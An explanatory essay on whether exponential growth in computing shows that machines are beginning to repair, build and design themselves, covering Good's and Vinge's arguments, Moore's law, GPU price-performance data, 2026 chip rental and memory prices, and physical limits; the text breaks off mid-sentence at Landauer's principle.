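# Exponential growth in computing and the claim that machines are beginning to repair themselves and build other machines

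## The claim, its four parts and the terms needed to test it

The number of components on a computer chip and the amount of calculation that a dollar buys have grown exponentially for more than half a century, meaning that they have multiplied by roughly the same factor in each equal span of years. Many writers conclude from this growth that machines are beginning to repair themselves and build other machines, and that machines will eventually design their own successors without people. Because these claims are about what machines do, they need evidence beyond measurements of computing growth.

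### How the argument runs

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in two steps. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), he imagined engineers who build a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby, educate it, teach it how it is built, and then ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. The main machines would also design simpler robots that take orders from people, while the robots' "brains" stay inside the main machines. From that point he expected an explosive development in science, far faster than any before it, and he guessed the date would be 1978.

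The usually quoted version came three years later, in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

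Neither step rests on a curve of hardware progress. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) added one in *Technological Singularity*, where he pointed to the "amazingly steady curve" of hardware over the previous decades and later quoted Good at length. From that trend he expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Ray Kurzweil later extended the same extrapolation to technology as a whole and called it the "law of accelerating returns". By September 2026 the argument had reached the news, when Kanchwala (2026), in *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory*, put "Robots Build Robots" in the headline and MixNews' *Роботы делают роботов* (2026) used much the same phrase in Russian.

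### Four claims and an inference

Hardware, robots and intelligence run together in all this, and the confusion is an old one. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings of "singularity", the word Vinge used for the point at which superhuman intelligence makes old models of the world useless. Some of the nine are about accelerating change in general, some about machines that improve themselves, some only about the limits of prediction. Sandberg's complaint was that writers mix up developments that may well happen in parallel but need not. The same treatment helps here. The argument contains four claims:

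- Computing grows exponentially.
- Machines repair themselves.
- Machines build machines.
- Machines design machines.

Each part of the claim can be true while the others are false. A program might design a chip that only a factory staffed by people can make. A robot might assemble copies of itself from drawings made entirely by people, but need a technician to repair it if it broke an arm.

The four claims come with an inference that the growth of computing has caused the other three developments or soon will. This inference needs at least two more premises: that more computing makes machines more capable, and that capability at calculation carries over into physical work, which takes parts, energy and factories.

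Vinge acknowledged that the first of these was shaky. He reported a 1992 workshop at which most participants thought computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years, while a minority suspected that single neurons do so much computation that the computers of the day might fall short by ten orders of magnitude. He also expected many false starts in developing the software. He wrote that if the minority was right, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because nobody would be able to automate the design work needed for further progress.

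That last remark reverses the main version of the argument, in which hardware growth leads to automated design. In the fallback version, automated design keeps the hardware growing. Both could be true at once, which would create a feedback loop in which better machines speed up the making of still better ones. But growth that people produced cannot by itself prove that the loop exists.

The record of dated forecasts also counts against predicting dates from the hardware curve. Both of Good's dates passed without an ultraintelligent machine, though Vinge's window is still open. Meanwhile, chips kept getting denser. The Computer History Museum's *1965* gives nearly 5 million transistors for an Intel Pentium in 1995 and more than a billion for later devices. The computing claim therefore held up for decades after a forecast about machine design had failed. That failure doesn't refute Good's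 reasoning, which needs only a machine that is better than people at design, whenever one arrives.

### Exponential growth and its lookalike

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal span of time, as savings do at a fixed rate of compound interest. The handiest summary is the doubling time, the time the quantity takes to double. If *g* is the continuous growth rate, then

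doubling time = ln 2 / *g* ≈ 0.693 / *g*

If computers become eight times faster in six years, the continuous growth rate is ln 8 divided by 6, or about 0.35 a year. Dividing 0.693 by 0.35 gives a doubling time of about two years, which is consistent with three doublings in six years. The same growth can also be correctly described as 41% a year, because speed increases by that much each year. But using 0.41 in the formula gives the wrong doubling time, 1.7 years. Published growth rates come in both forms, so it helps to check which one a source uses.

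On an ordinary graph, exponential growth looks almost flat for a long time and then rises steeply. The point where it seems to take off is an illusion, because it moves when the scale of the graph changes. Analysts therefore prefer a logarithmic axis, on which each equal step up multiplies the value by the same factor (1, 10, 100, 1,000) instead of adding the same amount. Exponential growth then appears as a straight line whose slope shows the growth rate. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* uses a logarithmic axis to chart transistor counts.

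A straight line on such a chart is weaker evidence than it looks, because an S-curve starts out almost straight too. An S-curve is growth that looks exponential at first and then slows as it nears a ceiling. Sandberg gives the simplest equation for one:

*X*′ = *r*(*K* − *X*)*X*

Here *X* is the quantity, *X*′ its rate of growth, *K* the ceiling and *r* a constant. While *X* is much smaller than *K*, the bracket hardly changes and growth is almost exponential. As *X* approaches *K*, the bracket shrinks towards zero, and so does the rate of growth.

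The slowdown in an S-curve becomes visible late. Suppose a quantity on such a curve starts with a doubling time of two years. At 1% of its ceiling, its current growth rate still implies a doubling time of 2.02 years, and at 10%, only 2.2 years. Getting from 1% to 10% takes about seven years, and ordinary noise in the data would make any bend over that period hard to see. A little over six years later, the quantity is at half its ceiling and the doubling time has risen to four years. A long period of apparently steady exponential growth is therefore compatible with a ceiling not far ahead, and learning about the ceiling requires looking at what drives the growth.

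The quantity on the chart also matters, because people call several things "computing power". A transistor is an electronic switch in which a small voltage turns a current on or off, and manufacturers make them by the million on a single piece of silicon, called a chip or integrated circuit. The number of transistors describes how a chip is built, while the number of FLOP describes how much arithmetic it does. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, such as 3.7 × 0.52, and FLOP/s is the number done per second. A chip that runs at a million billion FLOP/s for a day performs about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

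Price-performance is the computing performance bought per inflation-adjusted dollar. If a new chip is four times as fast as the old one and costs twice as much, price-performance has doubled. A company that buys ten times as many of the old chips has ten times the computing power but the same price-performance. Chip speed, price-performance and total computing power can all grow exponentially, but at different rates, so the growth rate of one is a poor guide to the others.

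### What Moore's law states

The most famous exponential trend in computing began as an observation about manufacturing cost. Moore (1965) made it in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, when he was director of research and development at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor. Putting more components into the same piece of silicon and package makes each component cheaper. But larger circuits also fail more often in manufacture, and past a certain size the failures push the cost per component up again. In 1965 the cheapest size was about 50 components per circuit.

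The first form of Moore's law is that this cheapest size doubles every year. Moore expected it to reach about 1,000 components in 1970 and 65,000 in 1975. He had little evidence for this. According to the Computer History Museum, he drew his line through five points covering 1959 to 1964. He was fairly sure of the short-term rate but called the longer-term rate "a bit more uncertain".

Ten years later the doubling had kept up, and Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, took the growth apart to see whether it could last. Complexity had risen about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20, finer lines for about 32, and clever circuit and device design for the remaining 100 or so. He saw no reason for the gains from area and line width to slow down soon, but thought that cleverness had at most another factor of four to give. Hence the second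 form of the law, a doubling every two years by the end of the 1970s. The arithmetic roughly bears him out, since area and finer lines alone had multiplied complexity 640-fold in sixteen years, which is a doubling every 1.7 years. (The figure of eighteen months that often goes with Moore's name appears in neither paper.)

Both forms of Moore's law describe the number of components on a chip, not speed, energy use or intelligence. Our World in Data remarks that a doubling of transistors does not directly matter in people's lives, but the capacity of the computers made from them does. The Computer History Museum describes the law as a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the semiconductor industry adopted the curve as a goal and engineers had to find new breakthroughs every year to stay on it. The trend is not a law of nature and takes a great deal of human work to sustain, which weakens it as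 a sign that machines no longer need people.

### Repair, assembly, replication, design

The other three claims depend on verbs that everyday speech uses loosely.

**Repair.** A machine repairs itself when it restores a lost function without a person diagnosing or fixing the fault. Some car tyres do this with a layer of sealant that flows into a nail hole and makes the tyre airtight again. A workaround, by contrast, keeps a machine working without fixing the damage, as when a run-flat tyre gets the driver home on its stiff sidewalls after a puncture. Workarounds can be extremely valuable, but each new fault leaves the machine with less spare capacity, so it can't work around faults indefinitely.

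**Assembly.** "Robots build robots" is true of a robot that fits arms onto other robots on a production line, in the same sense that a person who puts together a flat-pack bookcase has built a bookcase. Somebody else cut the boards, drilled the holes, counted out the screws and drew the instructions.

**Replication.** Self-replication means making a working copy that can itself make further copies. A strawberry plant does this by sending out a runner, which takes root and becomes a new plant with runners of its own. The plant needs only soil, water, air and sunlight. Engineers use the term "closure" for the share of the parts, energy, instructions and labour needed for a copy that the system itself supplies. A photocopier can reproduce its own manual but supplies almost nothing else needed to make another photocopier, so its closure is close to zero.

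**Design.** A cook who learns that a guest can't eat eggs, works out a new cake, bakes a trial one and judges the result has designed something, while a cook who follows a recipe is carrying out an existing design. The guest's requirement is the specification, a statement of what the design must do that the designer uses to check it. In autonomous machine design, a machine would set or interpret the specification, produce the design and verify it, without people making the decisions.

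Design is the easiest of the claim's four parts to overstate, because computers can take over many of its stages one at a time. In 1965 Moore hoped for automatic procedures that would turn a logic diagram into a finished circuit without special engineering, but even if they had worked perfectly, a person would still have drawn the diagram.

### What the people supplied

For each case that follows, we can ask what the machine did and what people supplied, including parts, energy, goals, diagnosis and checking. The answer sorts out most examples. Take a robot vacuum cleaner that drives back to its dock. The machine detects that its battery is low, finds the dock and connects. People supplied the dock and the electricity and decided which rooms to clean. They also empty the bin, check whether the floor is clean, and work out what went wrong when the vacuum stops under the sofa. It is fair to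 say that the vacuum recharges itself, but not that it looks after itself.

What people still do also limits how much faster the whole can go. Let a job take one unit of time, and let machines speed up a share *s* of it by a factor *k*. That share now takes *s*/*k*, while the rest still takes 1 − *s*, so the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. Suppose a new robot takes 100 days to develop, and machines can do 80 of those days' work ten times faster. Those 80 days shrink to 8 and the other 20 don't change, so the project takes 28 days, a speed-up of about 3.6. If the machines become ten times faster again, the project still takes nearly 21 days, a speed-up of 4.8. With *s* = 0.9, 10 days of other work would remain however fast the machines became, so the speed-up could never exceed 10.

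The usual mistake is to use a share of the tasks for *s*, which is a share of the time. A company that automates nine steps out of ten may have left the one that takes half the time, and then the ceiling on the speedup is 2. The formula also assumes that the remaining work stays the same size and that nobody does it while the machines are running. The first assumption fails if checking the machines' output adds to the human work, and the second fails if the work is reorganised so that people work alongside the machines instead of after them.

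An optimist can fairly reply that *s* is not fixed. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 lifts the ceiling from 10 to 100, and when *s* reaches 1 the only ceiling is *k*. Good's ultraintelligent machine is in effect a machine for which *s* equals 1, since by definition it beats people at every intellectual activity. But his definition covers only intellectual activities. Pouring the foundations of a chip factory, or running a new motor for a thousand hours to see whether it wears out, takes time that a cleverer designer may reduce but cannot eliminate by thought alone.

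## Measuring how fast computing grows

Quoted doubling times for computing range from under ten months to almost a decade, so whether the growth looks startling or ordinary depends largely on which quantity is measured.

### The same chips, several growth rates

The current argument centres on graphics processing units, or GPUs, which are chips that do many calculations at once. Manufacturers first built them to draw images for games, and AI companies now use them to train and run their models. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) collected the specifications of 102 GPUs that NVIDIA, the dominant maker, released for data centres between 2007 and 2025. They fitted an exponential curve, which appears as a straight line on a logarithmic axis, to each specification.

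The table compares their results with Moore's law. "16-bit" is the length of the numbers the chip works on. The two per-dollar doubling times follow from growth rates of 40.8% and 7.8% a year.

| Measure | Question it answers | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | How much circuitry fits on a chip? | 2 years (Moore's 1975 form) |
| 16-bit FLOP/s per chip | How fast is one chip? | 1.43 years |
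| 16-bit FLOP/s per watt | How much speed does a fixed power supply support? | 1.57 years (best chip of each year) |
| 16-bit FLOP/s per dollar | How much speed does a purchase buy? | 2.0 years |
| Memory bandwidth per chip | How fast can data reach the arithmetic circuits? | 3.4 years |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar | How much data delivery does a purchase buy? | 9.2 years |
| Rent per chip-hour | What does a user pay today? | None: rents fell until late 2025, then rose |

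Speed per chip grew by 62.3% a year, but the launch price also rose by 14.8% a year, so a dollar bought only about 41% more speed each year (1.623 / 1.148 ≈ 1.41). The price data are the weakest part of the dataset, because NVIDIA rarely publishes prices for its best chips, and Del Sozzo and colleagues had to drop about a third of the GPUs from the per-dollar analysis.

Speed per watt matters to the owner of a data centre whose grid connection limits how much power it can draw. The power rating of NVIDIA's best chip rose from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 watts in 2025, so part of the gain in speed came from using more electricity.

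Memory has grown much more slowly than arithmetic speed. The memory attached to a chip doubled every 3.29 years, and its bandwidth, the data the chip can fetch from that memory each second, doubled every 3.41 years. A chip that can do 1,000 trillion FLOP/s and fetch 4 trillion bytes a second has to do 250 operations on each byte to stay busy. A job that needs only 50 operations per byte leaves the arithmetic circuits idle four-fifths of the time, and making them twice as fast would not finish the job any sooner. Engineers call this the memory wall. In NVIDIA's chips, the ratio of 16-bit speed to bandwidth has risen by about a third each year, so a job has to do more and more arithmetic per byte to use a new chip's full speed.

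### Number formats and Huang's law

Computers store numbers in a fixed count of bits, or binary digits. FP64, FP32 and FP16 are 64-, 32- and 16-bit formats for numbers with a fractional part. They hold roughly sixteen, seven and three significant decimal digits, so π is 3.141593 in FP32 but about 3.14 in FP16. Shorter formats need less circuitry and memory, so halving the length usually doubles the speed. Low precision is enough for training an AI model but not for many scientific simulations.

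Speed has grown at a different rate in each format. FP16 speed doubled every 1.43 years and FP32 speed every 1.67. FP64 speed doubled every 2.05 years on chips with many 64-bit circuits and every 3.79 years on chips with few. For physicists who need FP64, NVIDIA's best chips have become slower since the H100 in 2022, because NVIDIA has given priority to the short formats that AI uses. AMD's best 2025 chip does FP64 arithmetic 63 times as fast as NVIDIA's.

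These differences are behind the most dramatic growth rate commonly quoted, "Huang's law". Named after NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, it is the claim that GPUs improve much faster than Moore's law. In one version, they get 25 times faster every five years, a doubling time of 1.08 years. NVIDIA's 2024 version is a thousandfold gain in eight years. It compares the P100, a 2016 chip that does 19 trillion FP16 operations a second, with the B200, a 2024 chip that does 20,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers. The B200 figure also relies on "sparsity", a shortcut that lets the chip skip half the multiplications if at least two numbers in every group of four are zero.

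Going from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4 accounts for a factor of about four, and sparsity for another factor of two. Without them, the thousandfold gain shrinks to about 130-fold, which is still a doubling every 1.1 years or so. But the comparison uses only five chips and starts just before NVIDIA added special circuits for multiplying grids of numbers in 2017. Del Sozzo and colleagues found growth of 73% a year across all 102 chips with the format held at 16 bits, even with sparsity included, compared with the 138% that Huang's law implies.

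NVIDIA has a fair defence, since if a model gives equally good answers with 4-bit numbers, its owner does get the extra speed. But the trend can't continue, because a 4-bit number has only sixteen possible values and two more halvings would leave a single bit.

Del Sozzo and colleagues also mixed number formats to some extent. NVIDIA's chips had no FP16 hardware before 2016, so the team used FP32 speeds for the early part of the FP16 series, which adds about one doubling to a dozen. From 2020, their FP32 series counts operations in TF32, an NVIDIA format that keeps only about as many digits as FP16. The growth rates for FP16 and FP32 are therefore somewhat inflated, though far less than the rate in Huang's law.

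### What the average dollar buys

A list of chip models gives a chip that hardly anyone bought the same weight as one that sold in the millions. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, avoided this in its 2026 estimate by weighting chips by sales. It took the quarterly sales of 24 AI chips from NVIDIA, AMD, Google, Amazon and two Chinese makers, put a price on each, and converted spending to constant 2025 dollars. For each quarter it then calculated

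price-performance = Σ (performance × units sold) / Σ (price × units sold)

If buyers spend $90 on a chip that scores 1 per dollar and $10 on a chip that scores 5, the average weighted by spending is 1.4, while the plain average is 3.

Epoch AI measures performance in bit-operations per second, which is a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. A chip that runs twice as fast on numbers half as long gets the same score for both, which removes most of the problem with Huang's law. But NVIDIA's B300 is about three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, so its score is still about 56% higher at 4 bits than at 8.

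Price-performance on this measure grew by about 49% a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. The 90% confidence interval is 36% to 66% a year, or doubling times of 2.3 to 1.4 years.

Working this out by hand can easily give a different answer. The average dollar bought about 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second in the first quarter of 2023 and 1.4 × 10¹² in the last quarter of 2025, which is 2.5 times as much after 2.75 years. The continuous growth rate is (ln 2.5) / 2.75, or 0.33 a year, so the amount a dollar buys grows about 40% a year and doubles every 2.1 years.

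The gap arises because the hand calculation uses two quarters and the fitted line uses twelve. Fitting a line to the logarithms of Epoch AI's quarterly values gives a threefold rise over the period. But the first quarter is about 29% above that line and the last only 9% above, so the two endpoints understate the rise. The first quarter was unusual because nearly a third of the money was spent on a mixed group of chips, including most of Google's, that scored well per dollar. By the end of that year the H100, which scored lower, accounted for 86% of spending. Starting the hand calculation one quarter later gives 48% a year, almost exactly the fitted figure.

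A single growth rate doesn't describe this series very well. Price-performance rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell, NVIDIA's next generation of chips. Blackwell's share of spending went from 20% at the end of 2024 to 79% a year later. Epoch AI gives most chips one price for their whole time on sale, so measured price-performance can improve only when buyers move to better models. The three years of data contain one big move of this kind, which is too little to show whether growth is speeding up. Starting the series in mid-2024 would give a doubling time of about a year.

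A longer comparison does support the 49%. NVIDIA's GB300, from the Blackwell generation, costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after adjusting for inflation, and delivers about 200 times the performance. Epoch AI calculates this as a 37-fold gain in performance per dollar over about nine years, or 49% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues' figure is 41%, but they did not adjust for inflation. Without that adjustment, Epoch AI's rate is 45%, so the two estimates are closer than they look.

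### The longer record

A doubling time of 1.7 years is short by historical standards, but not unprecedented. Epoch AI had earlier studied 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, most of them not specialised for AI, and found that FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.46 years. For the GPUs that AI researchers commonly used, the doubling time was 2.07 years, although the difference was within the margin of error.

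The same study lists older estimates for computers of all kinds. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2001 that the number of instructions per second that a dollar buys had doubled every 1.6 years. AI Impacts, a research group, estimated that the price-performance of ordinary processors has grown tenfold every 7.7 years since 1940, which is a doubling every 2.3 years. Over eighty years, Nordhaus's rate multiplies performance per dollar by about 10¹⁵, and AI Impacts' rate multiplies it by about 2.5 × 10¹⁰.

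Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of unit. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom found a doubling time of 1.7 years when they counted instructions and 2.3 years when they counted FLOP/s. Bergal's 2019 estimates for GPUs ranged from 4.4 years in FP32 to 1.8 years for a fast way of multiplying and adding in FP16.

The long record supports the claim that computing has grown exponentially, but shows no sign that growth is now faster than ever. If machines were already speeding up their own improvement, the effect might show up in price-performance. Through 2025, however, price-performance for AI chips improved at a rate within the range of estimates for computers that people designed decades ago. This is only weak evidence against such a speed-up, because a recent one might not have affected the chips on sale by then.

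### Rents rose in 2026

Many users of AI chips rent them by the hour, and for them the trend reversed. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers every month about the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract. Its *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that this price rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, so a dollar bought 28% less time on the same chip. SemiAnalysis also arranges rentals and sells data to investors, so it isn't disinterested, but other trackers show rises too.

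Before that, rents had been falling for years. According to the price history published with SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, one-year H100 contracts fell from between $2.70 and $3.40 in the first half of 2023 to between $1.45 and $1.95 in October 2025. Using the midpoints of those ranges, a dollar bought about 26% more H100 time each year, though the chip had not changed. By April 2026 the range had risen again, to between $2.10 and $2.70.

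Later rental prices are higher still. The data firm Silicon Data put the H100 at just under $2 an hour in January 2026 and close to $3 in August, according to *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026). On 28 November, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) listed $2.95 for the H100, $6.88 for the H200, $9.52 for the B200 and $10.85 for the B300. EconoTimes calls these prices "implied" and does not name the index behind them, so they are better for rough comparisons than for exact ones.

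In a rough comparison, the B300 has about 3.5 times the peak performance of the H100 in bit-operations, but at those prices it cost 3.7 times as much to rent. A dollar spent on renting therefore bought slightly less peak performance on the 2025 chip than on the 2022 one. For buyers, by contrast, Epoch AI estimates that the closely related GB300 offers 2.3 times the H100's performance per dollar. The H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100, with more and faster memory, but rented for 2.3 times as much. Renters were evidently paying for something other than peak arithmetic, probably the memory.

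Memory was scarce. Contract prices for DRAM, the working memory in computers, rose by about 80% in the second quarter of 2026 and 40% in the third, according to IT之家's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%* (2026), citing the market researcher TrendForce. In November, TrendForce forecast a further rise of 10% to 15% in the fourth quarter, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Together these rises would leave DRAM at nearly three times its price at the start of the year. TrendForce expected the increases to shrink through 2027, to between zero and 5% a quarter, but did not expect prices to fall.

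This looks like scarcity rather than a decline in the technology. An H100 did the same arithmetic in March as in October, so the chip itself can't explain the higher rent. SemiAnalysis found that half the providers it asked had sold out of H100s and H200s, and that customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September. The cost of memory had also pushed up the price of new servers, leading some operators to delay or abandon installations. Memory makers were giving priority to the costly stacked memory that sits beside AI chips, which left less capacity for ordinary DRAM. IT之家 relays a report that NVIDIA was considering putting a third less memory on a coming chip, because the same supply of DRAM could then equip 50% more chips.

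Both sides of the argument can use the distinction between scarcity and technology. An optimist can say that new chips are still improving and that rents will fall once factories catch up with demand. A sceptic can answer that developers run their programs on the computing they can afford, and for most of 2026 a dollar rented less of it. Epoch AI's estimate can't settle this because the series stops at the end of 2025. If the shortage lasts through 2027, as TrendForce's memory forecast suggests it might, the trend in purchase prices will be a poor guide to what users can run.

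### Errors to check for

Four questions catch most of the mistakes in claims about computing growth.

- **Is the figure per dollar or a total?** Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts growth in the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter at about 2.5 times a year. That is a doubling every nine months, but it includes the effect of buyers spending more money.

- **Is it about the best chip or the average one?** Google's TPU v6e, a chip it designed for its own AI work, delivered 3.6 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar in Epoch AI's data, about two and a half times the average at the end of 2025. It took less than 3% of spending that quarter, and Epoch AI priced it at what it cost Google, which no outside buyer could have paid. The error can also run the other way. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the best NVIDIA chip of each year improved faster than the whole range in speed but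 more slowly in speed per dollar, because its price rose by 22.7% a year.

- **Is the speed a peak or an achieved one?** Epoch AI and Del Sozzo and colleagues both use peak speeds from specification sheets, and so does the popular chart in Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), which also leaves out electricity and cooling. NVIDIA's peak figures assume a clock speed that a chip can hold only briefly before it gets too hot. If real programs always reached the same fraction of the peak, the growth rate would still be right. But the memory wall lowers that fraction for some jobs, while better software raises it for others. The safest evidence is the time that the same job takes on the old chip and the new one.

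- **Is the price advertised or paid?** In mid-October 2026, completed H100 rentals from specialist providers averaged $2.74 an hour while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The two samples differ, so the gap is only approximate. Advertised prices can also miss a change altogether, because providers tend to leave the price of short-term rentals fixed for long periods and simply run out of chips. An advertised price for a chip that nobody can get says little about what computing costs.

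## Finding what drives the growth and what could end it

Engineers have made computing cheaper in several different ways, and some of those ways work only once. The main one stopped working around 2005.

### How smaller transistors made faster computers

For about thirty years, shrinking a transistor improved almost everything about it. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974. Each time a transistor switches, it uses energy roughly equal to *CV*², where *V* is the supply voltage and *C* the capacitance, a measure of how much charge it takes to change the voltage. If it switches *f* times a second, its power is

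*P* = *CV*²*f*

Suppose engineers shrink every length and the voltage by a factor of 1.4. Then *C* falls by a factor of 1.4 and *V*² by a factor of 2, while the transistor can switch 1.4 times as fast. It uses half the power and takes up half the area, so the power per unit of area stays the same, a result called Dennard scaling. A chip of the same size could hold twice as many transistors, each 1.4 times as fast, without getting any hotter.

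It failed because the voltage could not keep falling. A transistor that is off still leaks a little current. Even in an ideal transistor at room temperature, the leakage grows tenfold for every 60 millivolts that designers take off the threshold, the voltage at which the transistor turns on. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, cite estimates that leakage rose from about 0.01% of switching power to about 10% as the smallest features on chips shrank from 1 micrometre to 0.1 micrometres. (CMOS is the type of transistor circuit in nearly all of today's chips.) Supply voltages are now around 0.7 volts. One argument that Ho and colleagues cite puts the practical minimum at 0.5 volts, with 0.2 needed to keep leakage acceptable and 0.3 to deliver enough current. Going from 0.7 to 0.5 volts would halve the switching energy, but by that argument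 further cuts in voltage would be impractical.

With the voltage fixed, the same 1.4-fold shrink gives a faster transistor that uses as much power as before in half the area, so heat per unit of area doubles. Chip makers therefore largely stopped raising clock speeds. The change is visible in the number of FLOP per joule, which doubled every 1.5 years until 2000 and every 2.7 years afterwards, according to estimates collected by Ho and colleagues.

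Engineers later fixed most of the leakage. In the 2010s they moved to FinFETs, transistors in which the control electrode wraps around a raised fin and shuts off the current more completely. If the 80 billion transistors in an H100 leaked as much as older flat ones, the chip would lose about 520 watts to leakage. At a leakage measured in FinFETs, the loss is about a hundredth of a watt. But this did not bring back Dennard scaling, because the voltage still can't fall by much.

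### Which of the replacements can work again

Since clock speeds stalled, most speed gains have come from doing more calculations at once, as GPUs do. This suits AI models, which mostly multiply large grids of numbers, but a job whose steps depend on each other gains little (Amdahl's law). More parallel units also need more transistors and more power, so this method continues only as long as both get cheaper.

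Specialised circuits save the transistors that a general-purpose chip uses to fetch instructions and route data. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it completes per clock cycle, while Ho and colleagues estimate that a bare 16-bit multiplier needs about 4,800. They assume that at least a third of the chip serves 16-bit arithmetic, which leaves roughly a tenfold overhead. Better specialisation could remove part of that overhead, but this would be a one-time gain and would make the chip less useful for other work.

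Using shorter numbers gives a larger gain, but the gain runs out sooner. The size of a simple multiplier grows with the square of the number of bits, so a 4-bit one needs only about 300 transistors. AI chips have already made most of the move to shorter numbers.

Manufacturers get around the limit on the size of a single piece of silicon, called a die, by joining several dies in one package. They can keep adding dies, but each one costs money and uses power. Sending a bit off a chip takes 1 to 10 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), compared with about 0.6 to send it across the chip. A bigger package is faster, but it doesn't by itself give more computing per dollar or per joule.

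Moving data is becoming the main use of energy in computing. According to Ho and colleagues, a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules, while fetching one bit from memory takes about 5. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore uses as much energy as about 500 operations. Wires on chips have had about the same capacitance per centimetre since at least 2007, so shrinking a chip reduces the capacitance of its wires only by making them shorter.

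The remaining method is to shrink transistors, the only one that engineers have repeated for sixty years. A recent manufacturing process is called "3 nm", but its neighbouring transistor gates are spaced about 48 nanometres apart. Ho and colleagues cite an industry roadmap in which the spacing falls to 38 nanometres by 2037. If the other dimension shrank in proportion, density would rise by a factor of only 1.6 in about fifteen years. Ho and colleagues think that physics allows much smaller transistors, but chipmakers were not planning to make them.

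### How much of the growth is money

Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train the largest AI models has grown about fivefold a year, doubling every five months. That is far faster than anything in the hardware record. Improvements in price-performance account for a factor of about 1.5 a year. The remaining factor of about 3.4 must come from higher spending, longer training runs, better use of the chips and possibly shorter number formats, which Epoch AI's price-performance measure doesn't count. On a logarithmic scale, price-performance accounts for only a quarter of the growth. If it were the only factor still improving, the doubling time would rise from five months to 1.7 years.

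Longer training runs and more efficient use of chips can't contribute to the growth for long. Suppose a developer trains for three months and gets 40% of the chips' peak speed. Training for a year at full peak speed, which nobody does, would multiply the computing by ten. At 3.4-fold a year, that is less than two years of growth. After that, nearly all the growth has to come from spending more money. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion would cost about $130 billion four years later.

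Spending across the industry is growing more slowly than this. Epoch AI puts the growth in computing power of all AI chips sold at 2.5-fold a year, which implies that spending on them rises about 1.7-fold a year. The largest training runs have therefore been growing about twice as fast as the supply of computing. They can do that by taking a larger share of the world's chips or by using them for longer, but a run that started with 1% of the available computing and doubled its share every year would need all of it in less than seven years.

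Electricity sets a similar limit. NVIDIA's best chips have doubled their 16-bit speed per watt every 1.57 years, or about 1.56-fold a year. If the computing used for training grows fivefold a year and runs stay the same length, their power draw must grow about 3.2-fold a year. At that rate, a one-gigawatt training run, which uses about the output of a large nuclear reactor, would grow within seven years to use all the electricity the world now generates. Nobody expects this, so the fivefold trend must slow well before then, even if chips keep improving at the same rate.

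An optimist can accept all of this and reply that a few more years of fast growth might produce machines that make the spending pay for itself. A graph of computing growth can't support that forecast, because it doesn't show what the machines will earn.

### Progress has become more expensive

The price-performance part depends on money too, because people have to invent each improvement. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much research Moore's law takes. They calculated an effective number of researchers by dividing chip companies' research spending by the wages of skilled workers. By the 2010s, keeping chip density doubling at the same rate took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. That is an increase of about 7% a year, or a doubling roughly every decade.

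A measure based on density alone may overstate the decline, because the same researchers also made chips more efficient and easier to design. But those gains would have to be very large to cancel an 18-fold increase in research effort. The steady line on the chart would have started to bend if that effort had not also grown exponentially. Whether machines can now supply the extra effort is a separate question, which depends on how much AI research each additional unit of effort yields.

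Manufacturing prices may be rising as well. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, reportedly plans price increases for 2027. This is weaker evidence than the research figures, because a supplier in high demand can charge more even if its costs haven't changed. A more expensive wafer (the silicon disc that manufacturers cut into chips) may also still make computing cheaper if it holds enough extra transistors.

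### How far physics allows chips to go

The best-known physical limit concerns erasing information. Landauer's principle, after the physicist Rolf Landauer, states that erasing one bit releases at least

*E* = *kT* ln 2

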